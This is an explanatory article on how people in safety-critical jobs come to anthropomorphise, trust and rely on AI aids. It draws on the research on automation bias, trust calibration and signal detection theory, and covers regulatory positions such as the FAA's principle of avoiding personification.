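# Anthropomorphism and emotional attachment to AI in safety-critical work

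## Trust, reliance and situation awareness

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities, such as understanding, intention or feeling, to something that is not human. It becomes a safety concern in work where a wrong decision can kill, injure or cause major damage, such as flying, medicine, the use of weapons and the control of industrial plants. People in these safety-critical jobs now work alongside AI systems, and some come to treat a system as a colleague, or grow attached to it and feel loyalty towards it or distress at its loss. Researchers disagree about whether this leads people to trust the system more than its performance deserves. Some regard human-like AI as a hazard. Others think that human-like signals, such as a hesitant tone of voice, can help an operator judge a machine. A third group attributes the problem to automation itself, and expects people to rely on it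 too much whether or not it seems human.

Adam Hart, a nurse, was helping in the emergency department of a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, when an elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's computer system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. Euronews (2025) reported that under the hospital's protocol, Hart was supposed to give her a large dose of intravenous fluid at once. But Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, and that much fluid could end up in her lungs. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the charge nurse told Hart to go ahead anyway because of the alert. Hart refused, and a physician who overheard the argument stepped in.

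The alert was a flag on a screen, with no face or voice, yet it nearly determined the treatment. It is less clear whether anyone in the room trusted it. The charge nurse had a protocol to follow and a very sick patient, and might have given the same order while doubting the software.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance an act

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. Reliance is what the person then does, such as following the advice, leaving the autopilot engaged or skipping a check.

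Lee and See treat trust as an attitude shaped by beliefs about a system, such as the belief that it has been right all week. Trust shapes the intention to use the system, and the operator acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Often they don't allow it. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect whether trust leads to use.

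People may also respond to a system they don't trust. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that colleagues have trouble trusting the alerts from a central monitoring team, and estimated that about half are false. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, so counting only their responses would overstate their trust in the system.

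Questionnaires can also mislead, because a person's general readiness to trust automation is a poor guide to whether that person will misuse it. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment that sorted people by their score on a scale of complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the high scorers caught 53.4 per cent of its failures and the low scorers only 18.7 per cent, the opposite of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest, tentatively, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

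Lee and See name three foundations of trust in a system: performance (what it does and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether that method suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). In trust between people, purpose corresponds to benevolence, the belief that the other person means well. An operator who attributes good intentions to a machine may therefore be trusting it for reasons other than its track record.

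### Calibration, overtrust and undertrust

The aim of good design is trust that matches the system's capability. Lee and See call this match calibration. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is undertrust, which they call "distrust".

A person's trust can match a system's average reliability and still be wrong for particular conditions. Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, built a simulated submarine periscope with an aid that identified ships. The aid was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog, which made it right half the time overall. Someone who trusted it moderately on every trial would match that average, but would trust it too little in clear weather and too much in fog. Such trust lacks what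 Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system.

People are not well placed to judge whether their trust in a system is calibrated, because this requires independent evidence of how the system performs. For *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and asked whether their trust matched their chosen system's performance. Those who trusted the system more tended to say that it did. Rehman points out that this is perceived calibration, which may differ from actual calibration. An operator who trusts a system too much would presumably also say that their trust matches its performance.

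The usual terms for the behaviour that follows from poor calibration come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is overreliance. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. Disuse is failing to use automation that would have helped, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers.

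False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who set alarm thresholds without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, and that an alarm sounds for 18 of them and for one in ten of the other 980. Staff will hear 116 alarms, 98 of them false. The alarm detects sepsis fairly well, and a nurse who learns to ignore it is responding sensibly to experience, but she risks missing the 18 patients it correctly identifies.

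In this scheme, abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effects on the people who must work with it. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. Hart's case partly fits this description, since the protocol turned a prediction into an order. The hospital would not comment on the case, and said that AI supports the judgment of its care teams and does not supersede it.

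### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions over other evidence, and to miss what the system does not flag. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on the system's wrong advice. Giving Hart's patient the fluid would have been one. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the system does not flag, as when a septic patient triggers no alert and nobody checks further. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people make both kinds of error when a decision aid is imperfect.

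Errors made while using automated tools do not prove overtrust. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because, they argue, several different mechanisms can produce behaviour that looks like it. A nurse who misses an unflagged patient may have assumed that the software would flag anyone who needed attention, or may have had too many patients. The difference matters because organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, and Alberdi and colleagues warn that these do not address every cause.

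### Situation awareness

Hart knew something about the patient that did not fit the alert, and so could challenge it. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley calls this kind of knowledge situation awareness and divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. At the bedside in Henderson, Hart saw the catheter (perception), understood that the patient's kidneys were failing (comprehension), and foresaw fluid in her lungs (projection).

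An aid can supply one level of situation awareness and leave the others to the operator. UC Davis Health in California tried a chest-worn sensor called BioButton on its bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, told Scientific American that its alerts flagged changes in vital signs without specifics. The alerts supplied perception, but nurses had to work out what the changes meant. The hospital had also told nurses that the device could help detect hemorrhagic strokes early. Beebe objected that heart rate, temperature and breathing change late in such a stroke, well after the patient's speech slurs or the patient becomes hard to wake. After about a year, the hospital decided against the device, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

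Situation awareness matters to trust because it gives the operator evidence that the machine lacks. Ziad Obermeyer, a professor of health policy at Berkeley, notes that hospital models mostly analyse electronic records, which leave out how a patient walks or answers questions. An operator who stops gathering such evidence, through overtrust or exhaustion, has nothing to check the advice against.

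### Telling good advice from bad

Researchers can measure how well an operator checks recommendations using signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence. Counting accepted recommendations is not enough, because accepting most advice is the right policy when most of it is right. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe the theory's main contribution as separating sensitivity from response bias, which ordinary accuracy scores combine. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well a person distinguishes two kinds of case, such as correct and incorrect recommendations. Response bias, written c, is how readily the person says yes to either kind.

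A hypothetical aid gives 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. Operator A accepts 72 of the right ones (a proportion of 0.90) and 8 of the wrong ones (0.40). Operator B accepts 78 of the right ones (0.975) and 17 of the wrong ones (0.85). These two proportions summarize each operator's performance.

The theory assumes that each recommendation seems more or less sound to the operator, who accepts it if it seems sound enough to pass some cut-off. Right advice tends to seem sounder than wrong advice, but the impressions vary, so they form two overlapping bell curves. The measure d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Calculating it from the proportions requires the function z, where z(p) is the number of standard deviations from the centre below which a share p of a standard bell curve lies. So z(0.50) is zero, and z is negative for proportions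 under a half. As McMaster University explains in its introduction to the method, a point 1.28 standard deviations above the centre leaves 10 per cent of the curve in the tail beyond it, so z(0.90) is 1.28.

For Operator A, d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.40) = 1.28 + 0.25 ≈ 1.53. For Operator B, d′ = z(0.975) − z(0.85) = 1.96 − 1.04 ≈ 0.92. An operator who could not tell right advice from wrong would score zero, so B can tell them apart, but much less well than A.

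The bias c is minus half the sum of the same two z values, and it measures how far the cut-off lies from the neutral point midway between the curves. It is about −0.51 for A and −1.50 for B. A negative c means a bias towards yes, so both operators lean towards accepting, B far more strongly than A.

Accuracy alone would have hidden most of this. A makes the right decision 84 times in 100 (72 correct acceptances and 12 correct refusals) and B 81 times, while an operator who accepted everything unread would be right 80 times. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives an example in which accuracy misleads in the opposite way. One person scores 84 per cent on a memory test and another 74, yet d′ is about 2 for both, because the lower scorer says yes too freely.

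A strongly negative c does not by itself show overtrust. B has weak sensitivity and the aid is right four times in five, so 81 correct decisions is the most that any cut-off could achieve. Maximising correct decisions is the right goal if both kinds of mistake do equal harm, but in safety-critical work they seldom do. If accepting wrong advice can kill and refusing right advice only causes a few minutes' delay, B accepts far too much. With sepsis, delay is also dangerous, so the best cut-off is harder to work out.

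The two numbers are fully independent only if both bell curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that this cannot be tested with yes-or-no decisions. If the assumption fails, a change in readiness alone can change d′. In small samples, a single decision can also shift d′ noticeably. If B had refused one more wrong recommendation, d′ would have risen from 0.92 to 1.12. Carter and colleagues use d′, which describes actions, as their measure of trust calibration. This is reasonable as a test of how accurately people use an aid, but d′ is closer to what Lee and See call resolution than to a measure of how well a person's attitude matches the machine.

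Even so, the separation lets researchers ask precisely what a human-like feature does. A friendly voice could make operators more willing to accept advice, worse at telling good advice from bad, or both. The table starts with Operator A's values and changes one at a time to Operator B's, with counts rounded to whole recommendations.

| Operator | d′ | c | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) |
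|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.53 | −0.51 | 72 | 8 |
| A, but as ready to accept as B | 1.53 | −1.50 | 79 | 15 |
| A, but only as discerning as B | 0.92 | −0.51 | 67 | 10 |
| B | 0.92 | −1.50 | 78 | 17 |

If people become readier to accept advice but are no worse at judging it, they accept nearly twice as much wrong advice, while total accuracy stays at about 84 per cent. If only their discernment worsens, they accept just two more wrong recommendations than before but also reject five more right ones. The two problems need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in response bias, and the remedies that work for it would fail if the inspectors had lost their ability to see the faults.

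## Why people attribute understanding and emotion to AI

The sepsis alert in Henderson had no name, face or voice, but the makers of other systems have added all three. Adding such features on purpose is anthropomorphic design, whereas anthropomorphism is an observer's attribution of human qualities to a machine. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, complain that researchers often use one word for both, which makes it hard to tell whether an effect comes from a machine's features or from what people read into them.

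Phillips and de Visser give the example of a robot with eyes that moves away when a person approaches. Observers interpret the same design differently. One concludes that the robot is frightened, another that it is politely making way, and an engineer who knows that the robot doesn't see with its eyes may attribute neither emotion nor intention to it. Phillips and de Visser suggest that design features prompt a first impression, which the machine's behaviour then strengthens or corrects.

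People also anthropomorphise things that weren't designed to seem human. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. The players attributed mental states even to the word games, perhaps because a puzzle can feel like an opponent. Removing a system's name and face may therefore reduce anthropomorphism, but probably won't end it.

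### Moving shapes, ELIZA and polite users

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animated film of moving triangles and a circle. Viewers described a story of pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Heider later explained that the film is chaotic if one sees only movements, but that "a unified structure appears" once viewers attribute motives to the shapes. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) quote this remark in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* as an early statement of the idea that people see minds in things partly to make sense of them.

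Stewart Guthrie and Justin Barrett, who study the origins of religion, offer an evolutionary explanation, summarised by Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) in their review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They propose that our ancestors benefited from seeing agents even where there were none, because mistaking a windblown bush for a predator does little harm, while missing a real predator can be fatal. Signal detection theory would describe this as a strong bias towards answering "yes" to whether an agent is present. This explanation is plausible but difficult to test. The risks may also be reversed in a control room, where seeing a watchful agent that isn't there could be the more dangerous mistake.

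In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a chatbot that picked out keywords in what a user typed and replied with stock phrases, often turning the user's statement into a question. Even users who knew how limited it was began to attribute motives and understanding to it. Weizenbaum later wrote that very short exposure to the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people." Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to see more understanding in a program than its workings justify. Weizenbaum based his account on observation and ran no controlled experiment, but ELIZA does show how little a program needs to do to produce the effect.

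From the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues tested this kind of response in the laboratory. In a 1997 experiment, people did more work for a computer that had helped them. People in these studies agreed that computers are not human and that people should not treat them as human. In 2000 Nass and Youngme Moon attributed the behaviour to mindlessness. In their account, a few cues, such as words on a screen, a response to each input or a job that people usually do, trigger a social habit, and the person stops noticing signs that the habit doesn't fit. An operator who thanks a machine may therefore have no false beliefs about it, so courtesy alone is poor evidence of overtrust.

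The habit of treating computers socially may also wear off. When researchers repeated some of the early experiments about 30 years later, people no longer treated desktop computers socially, possibly because they had learned separate habits for dealing with familiar machines. If so, an operator might behave socially towards a new AI assistant but not towards the older equipment beside it.

### Thinking and feeling

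In 2007 the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that people judge minds along two dimensions, agency and experience. Agency covers planning, self-control, communication and moral action, while experience covers feelings such as hunger, pain and pleasure. A person can therefore think a machine plans very well without thinking it can suffer.

Culture can affect how much thought people attribute to robots without affecting how much emotion they attribute, or the reverse. Freire and colleagues describe research by Nicolas Spatola and others on animism, the belief that objects and natural things have life or spirit. Stronger animistic beliefs went with attributing more thought to robots but no more emotion among East Asian participants, and more emotion but no more thought among Western participants.

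An operator who says that the aid "worked out" where a leak is attributes agency to it, while one who says that it is "worried" about the leak attributes experience to it, and perhaps good intentions too. The first remark is about what the aid can do and the second is about whether it means well, which is Lee and See's distinction between performance and purpose.

### The three-factor theory

People describe shapes, chatbots and word games in human terms, but not everyone does so, and not all the time. The most influential explanation of this variation is the three-factor theory that Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in *On seeing human* (2007). The first factor is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply. The second is the need to understand, predict and control what a thing does, which psychologists call effectance motivation. The third is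 the desire for company, or sociality motivation.

A hypothetical operator is alone in the control room of a chemical plant, ten hours into a night shift. An AI aid recommends pressure settings without giving reasons. All three factors seem to make this operator more likely to treat the aid as a colleague, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

**Knowledge of humans.** People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they reason from that knowledge when they meet something unfamiliar. Young children understand people before they understand animals or machines. They anthropomorphise freely, and do so less as they learn more. People also draw on their knowledge of humans when something looks human. The night operator knows a great deal about colleagues and almost nothing about how the aid works, so they are likely to reason about it as if it were a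 colleague. An operator trained in how the aid works could reason from that training instead.

Experience with a system may not be enough to stop people from attributing a mind to it. Freire and colleagues cite research in which people who used language models more often were more willing to attribute consciousness to them. This does not prove that use causes the belief, since people who already see a mind in a chatbot may use it more. But frequent use mainly teaches people what a system's output is like. An operator could read a decision aid's recommendations for years and learn little about how it produces them.

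**The need to predict and control** is the factor with the best experimental support. Waytz and colleagues first asked 49 students how often their computers malfunctioned. Those who reported more malfunctions were more likely to feel that the machine had a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52). In a second group of 63, who rated whether their computer behaved as if it had beliefs and desires, the correlation was 0.34.

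Malfunctions are also associated with other things, such as an owner's lack of skill, so the researchers then ran an experiment that varied only whether the descriptions of 30 robotic gadgets made them sound predictable. In the predictable version, owners of Clocky, a furry alarm clock, could program it either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. In the unpredictable version, it did one or the other. On a scale from 1 to 7, 32 participants rated how far each gadget had a mind, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69.

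The difference is small, and both averages are near the bottom of the scale. The researchers had asked for literal answers, and most people evidently did not believe that an alarm clock has a mind. The participants also rated the unpredictable gadgets as less efficient (3.34 against 4.11), so they saw more mind in the machines they thought performed worse. The night operator might curse a faulty aid like a stubborn workmate and also trust it less because it is faulty.

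Waytz and colleagues also found that people anthropomorphised more when they had an incentive to predict a thing's behaviour accurately. An operator responsible for a chemical plant has a very strong incentive to do this. In the study's last experiment, anthropomorphising something made it seem more predictable and easier to understand. This could be a problem for situation awareness, because operators may feel able to anticipate a machine when they can't. An operator who explains the aid's odd recommendations by deciding that it is "being cautious tonight" may stop looking for a failed sensor.

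A later and much larger study supports the link with control. For *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) surveyed 885 people in the United States and found that people anthropomorphised a gadget more when they thought it was less controllable.

One proposed explanation is that people anthropomorphise because they need company. Epley and colleagues reported in 2008 that lonelier people anthropomorphised gadgets more, and that making people feel lonely had a similar effect. Xiao and colleagues mainly set out to repeat the first finding, and they found little or no sign of it. Their result deserves weight because reviewers had approved the plan before any data existed, which leaves less room for selective reporting. Chambers (2024), in the editor's summary *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link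 between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, calls the study a non-replication and adds that later attempts to induce loneliness had already given mixed results. One reviewer was concerned that participants gave low anthropomorphism ratings overall. If nearly everyone scores near the bottom, a real but weak relationship is hard to detect.

Wanting company may matter more than being lonely. In Guingrich and Graziano's study, loneliness on the first day was almost unrelated to how much people later anthropomorphised Replika (a correlation of 0.03), but the desire for someone to talk to, for support or for company "right now" was correlated with it (0.40). They note that chronic loneliness can make people distrustful and less inclined to approach anyone, which might explain the difference. Among those who played word games, the desire for company made no significant difference (0.07), so the link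 seems to depend on interacting with something that can plausibly provide company. The study measured this desire but did not manipulate it, so another trait could explain the link.

Experiments that manipulated people's sense of connection have produced conflicting results. The Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to "Reconnect" Through Anthropomorphism* describes work led by Jennifer Bartz of McGill University, in which reminding people of someone close to them made them anthropomorphise less. But PsyPost's *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* (2023) describes an experiment in which people induced to feel connected saw robots as more human-like, while people induced to feel disconnected did not differ from a control group.

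*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), a paper on why people respond differently to chatbots, cites 2025 survey research that did find loneliness associated with anthropomorphism and with trust in chatbots. Because the findings on loneliness conflict, being alone is a weak reason to expect the night operator to anthropomorphize the aid. Wanting someone to talk to, and having an aid that talks, is a better reason, but the evidence for it comes from a companion app, which people open to chat, and not from a plant-control system.

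None of these studies observed operators at work. Their participants were mostly students and paid volunteers, and a mistake cost them nothing.

### Does resisting take effort?

Some psychologists propose that people automatically see intentions in a machine and need mental effort to think of it as a mechanism instead. If so, people should anthropomorphize machines more when their minds are busy, and perhaps also when they are tired, as an operator on a night shift may be.

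The most direct evidence comes from three experiments in *Cognitive load increases anthropomorphism of humanoid robot*. A humanoid robot watched participants while the researchers varied the participants' mental workload. The first two experiments indicated that people use limited mental resources when they switch from seeing the robot as having intentions to seeing it as a physical object. In the third, the researchers varied whether people thought about what the robot was observing or why it was observing it. Thinking about why, which already treats the robot as having purposes, led people to anthropomorphize it automatically.

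A 2010 experiment by Eun-Ju Lee bears more closely on trust. Participants liked a computer that flattered them, but they also grew suspicious of it and became more likely to dismiss its answers. The suspicion disappeared when they had to do a second task at the same time. People apparently need spare attention to doubt a machine that flatters them. This is worrying for cockpits and emergency departments, where people are often busiest when they most need to be doubtful.

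But load and fatigue are different. These experiments briefly gave alert people too much to do, whereas an operator on a quiet night shift may have too little to do for hours. Fatigue could weaken the same mental control, which would fit the theory, but neither set of experiments tested whether it does.

### What fluent language adds

For most of history, anything that could hold a conversation was a person. Descartes thought the only reliable outward sign of thought was the ability to use words appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances, and he believed no machine could do it. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test of machine intelligence in which an interrogator exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Treating conversation as a sign of thought caused few practical problems while machines conversed badly. Language models, AI systems trained on text,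 now converse well on almost any subject, and people still interpret their output as they would a person's words.

Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind behind text because the text has features that normally come from one, such as coherence, self-reference, emotional expression and apparent responsiveness to the reader. The term extends ordinary pareidolia, such as seeing a face in a cloud or an electrical socket. People can perceive a mind even when the text is not enough evidence of one. Freire and colleagues also suggest that the impression may persist when people know they are dealing with a computer, much as people still see the face when they know they are looking at a socket.

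The night operator's aid could display "Pressure rising in vessel 4" or "I'm a little concerned about vessel 4. I've been keeping an eye on it since midnight." Both messages could be based on the same reading. The second also implies a speaker who feels concern and has watched the vessel for hours, and a language model can produce it whether or not anything has been monitoring the vessel.

The way people talk about these systems may strengthen the impression. Freire and colleagues point out that in the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents the program as a speaker who means something. They describe this as a possible reinforcement of the impression, not its cause.

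The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that ELIZA differs from language models in an important way, because the impression that ELIZA means what it says soon fades in conversation, while with a language model it lasts. Freire and colleagues reply that a longer-lasting impression is not necessarily more accurate, and that better performance might simply strengthen the ELIZA effect. Their paper is a review and does not measure how strong the effect is or how much of it remains after training.

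### When the attribution is right

Describing a machine in human terms can be accurate. Freire and colleagues recommend judging each capacity on its own evidence. The night operator might believe that the aid is good at diagnosing faults, that it is keeping watch over the plant, and that it cares whether anyone gets hurt. Any one of these beliefs could be true without the others.

Competence is the easiest attribute to check, because the operator or the plant's engineers can compare the aid's diagnoses with the faults that turned up. In 2026 it is often reasonable to believe that an aid is competent. The strongest language models perform at an expert level on many technical tasks, and an operator who refused on principle to credit one with skill could trust it too little.

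Whether such skill amounts to understanding is more contentious. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that it does not, using a thought experiment about an octopus that eavesdrops on messages between two stranded people. The octopus learns the patterns in the messages well enough to impersonate one of the people, but it fails when a good reply depends on circumstances it has never been able to observe. But Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. Altering that representation changed the model's moves, which is evidence that text-like training can produce more than surface patterns.

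For an operator, the practical question is whether the aid will remain skilled in situations its data don't cover. The octopus example is a useful warning about this, and an operator can heed it without settling the argument about meaning. For example, an aid may be superb at diagnosing recorded faults but have no information about a smell of gas in the corridor.

People tend to expect skill and vigilance together, because a skilled human colleague in the same room will usually notice trouble without being asked. In software, they are separate engineering choices. A language model that runs only when someone types a question monitors nothing between questions, however good its answers are. Another system may check 40 sensors every second but not a forty-first. The plant's engineers can look up which kind of system they have. An operator who infers vigilance from the quality of the aid's conversation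 is likely to make errors of omission by relying on it to monitor things it doesn't.

Whether an AI can feel concern is the hardest question, because there is no agreed theory of consciousness. Most experts doubt that present systems feel anything. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 3.39 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, and 82.42 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, the median AI researcher estimated a 1 per cent chance that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024 and a 25 per cent chance that they would exist by 2034. Those figures are opinions about earlier systems, and they don't rule out feeling in future ones. Freire and colleagues conclude that human-like dialogue alone is not enough evidence of feeling. The answer may matter less for safety than it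 seems to, since an aid that cared about the workers could still misread a gauge.

An operator can judge a machine's capacities one by one and still talk about what it wants. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals, which he calls the intentional stance, is often the best way to predict it. Someone playing against a chess program will do better by assuming that it "wants" to protect its queen than by trying to trace its calculations. The player can assume this without taking a view on whether the program has an inner life. Similarly, a pilot who thinks of the autopilot as trying to hold 10,000 feet will rightly expect it to correct for a gust. Banning such language from cockpits and control rooms would remove a useful shortcut.

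The shortcut works while the system's behaviour fits the goal people attribute to it. In Carter and colleagues' periscope simulation, someone who assumed the aid was trying to identify ships would have predicted its behaviour perfectly in clear weather. In fog the aid was wrong every time. Thinking about its goal would not have revealed this, because the operator needed to know how fog affected its accuracy.

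## The case for presenting AI as a machine

People who want AI in operations to look and sound like equipment point to cases like the periscope aid in fog. They argue that operators need to learn what a system measures and how it fails, and that a name, a voice or talk of teamwork encourages them to rely on what they know about people instead.

### The FAA's principle

In July 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, advised treating AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human." This is the third of seven guiding principles in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, and is titled "Avoid Personification". The FAA grants that names such as Siri and Alexa may be effective marketing, but thinks they do not contribute to the safe operation of complex systems.

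The FAA argues against personifying AI because doing so makes it unclear who is responsible for safe operation and misleads pilots about how a system will fail. Regulators have learned from long experience with cockpit automation that pilots need a solid understanding of its modes and malfunctions. A machine that does a job a person used to do may still fail in ways that no person would. The FAA wants pilots to understand that such a system is not "another human with whom they can reason or negotiate."

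The FAA applies the principle to its own vocabulary. It says AI can perform autopilot functions but does not call it a copilot. It accepts that AI can affect the crew's duties, but does not describe it as taking part in crew resource management, the practices by which pilots share information, divide up tasks and challenge each other's mistakes. The FAA even avoids writing about trust in AI.

None of this binds airlines or manufacturers. The FAA wrote its principles to guide future requirements, and Version I of the roadmap still appears to be current in December 2026. The requirements are still some way off. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US Department of Transportation's repository, describes uncertainty about how to use and certify such systems with confidence.

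European regulators talk about AI differently. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects "human-AI teaming" this decade, while the FAA offers no timetable, according to AIN's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024). EASA's first proposed AI rules, published in November 2025, cover systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that public comments had closed and EASA had yet to respond to them.

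The two agencies' positions may be closer than their wording suggests. FOR-DEC AI, one of the systems EASA examined at its September conference, helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the pilot remains the decision-maker. Software like that could count as cooperative without a human name, face or personality.

The FAA bases its principle on aviation experience and the logic of certification, and it cites no experiment comparing personified systems with plain ones. Pilots gained most of that experience with autopilots and flight computers that did not seem like colleagues.

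### Tools or teammates

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that the idea of a machine teammate misleads designers as well as users. Designers who set out to build a teammate tend to copy human abilities, and so neglect what computers do better than people, such as searching enormous databases or reading sensors that detect what humans can't.

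Shneiderman would rather build "supertools" and "tele-bots", devices that extend what a person can do while leaving that person in control. One of his examples is the surgical robot, which makes finer movements than an unaided hand could, under the surgeon's direction. Neither the surgeon nor the patient gains anything from regarding it as a colleague. Shneiderman isn't asking for less automation. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, and the photographer still decides what to photograph and when.

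He also points to cash machines. Some early ones had names such as Tillie the Teller, but the personas disappeared and customers did not miss them. This example is a weaker guide to safety-critical work than the surgical one, because a cash machine does only a few things, all listed on the screen, whereas an operator may ask a language model almost anything.

Culley and Madhavan (2013) warned in *A note of caution regarding anthropomorphism in HCI agents* (HCI is human-computer interaction) that people may trust a human-like agent more than its capabilities justify. How much human-like features change what people do has to be measured separately, through experiments on reliance.

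### Expecting human errors

People routinely infer one ability from another. They assume that a colleague who can diagnose a rare engine fault can also read a fuel gauge, because people usually master the easy parts of a job before the hard ones. This inference is so reliable among people that they hardly notice making it. But an AI system can be excellent at the hard task and poor at the easy one, and an operator who thinks of it as a colleague has no reason to expect that.

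Suppose a power company tries out an AI agent that succeeds at nine in ten turbine-monitoring tasks, but only three in ten tasks that involve writing the software that controls the turbines. A manager who had watched it monitor turbines for a month would have learned very little about whether to let it write that software.

An engineer can also be good at one of these jobs and bad at the other, and the programming tasks may be harder. But a manager can look at an engineer's job title and work history, and the engineer can say "I've never done this before". With an AI agent, the manager needs separate test results for each kind of task.

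Experiments confirm that people expect AI to be more consistent than it is. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, and still did after seeing evidence to the contrary. They also tended to overestimate the agents' performance relative to their own.

People also expect AI to choose as humans do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), researchers asked people to predict the choices that the language model GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf. They then compared the average prediction with what the model and other people chose. On average, participants thought the model's choices were closer to human ones than they really were.

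The same habit can make people trust a system too little. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which an error on an easy task lowered people's estimates of accuracy more than an error on a difficult one. This is a sensible way to judge a person, since a pilot who misreads a clock probably shouldn't be flying. But an AI system that miscounts runway lights may still be the best available way to assess engine vibration, and a crew that switches it off because of the miscount loses that assessment too.

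These findings support the argument's first claim, that people carry human expectations over to machines. They don't establish its second, that a human-like presentation is to blame, because neither experiment on people's expectations compared human-like and machine-like versions of the same AI. People may bring these expectations to anything called "AI". If so, removing a human name and voice would help less than the FAA hopes, and operators would still need to learn where each system fails.

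### When silence sounds like "all clear"

The argument about situation awareness concerns what an operator stops looking for. Suppose a pilot is flying a cargo turboprop alone at night, in cloud, with a spoken assistant that has a name and a calm voice. Over the past hour, the assistant has discussed the weather at the destination, answered questions about fuel and corrected a radio frequency. It receives the aircraft's speed, altitude, position and fuel level, but has no ice detector or camera. Ice is now forming on the wings and on the windscreen wiper arm, where the pilot could see it with a torch.

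The first level of situation awareness is perception, which for a pilot includes looking outside. A pilot with a human copilot can reasonably look outside less, because the copilot also looks. A pilot who comes to treat an AI assistant as a copilot may look outside less too, but the assistant doesn't look outside, so nobody is watching when the pilot isn't.

The second level is comprehension. Ice adds drag, the autopilot raises the nose to hold altitude, and over several minutes the aircraft loses ten knots. The assistant receives the airspeed reading but only checks whether it has reached a fixed minimum, which it hasn't yet. A human colleague, who also wants to get home safely, would wonder why the airspeed was falling. The pilot notices the lower speed but assumes the assistant would have mentioned anything important, and doesn't connect the drop with ice.

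The third level is projection. The pilot expects a colleague to speak up while there is still time to descend into warmer air. But the assistant will warn the pilot only when the speed reaches the minimum, and by then the aircraft may be close to a stall.

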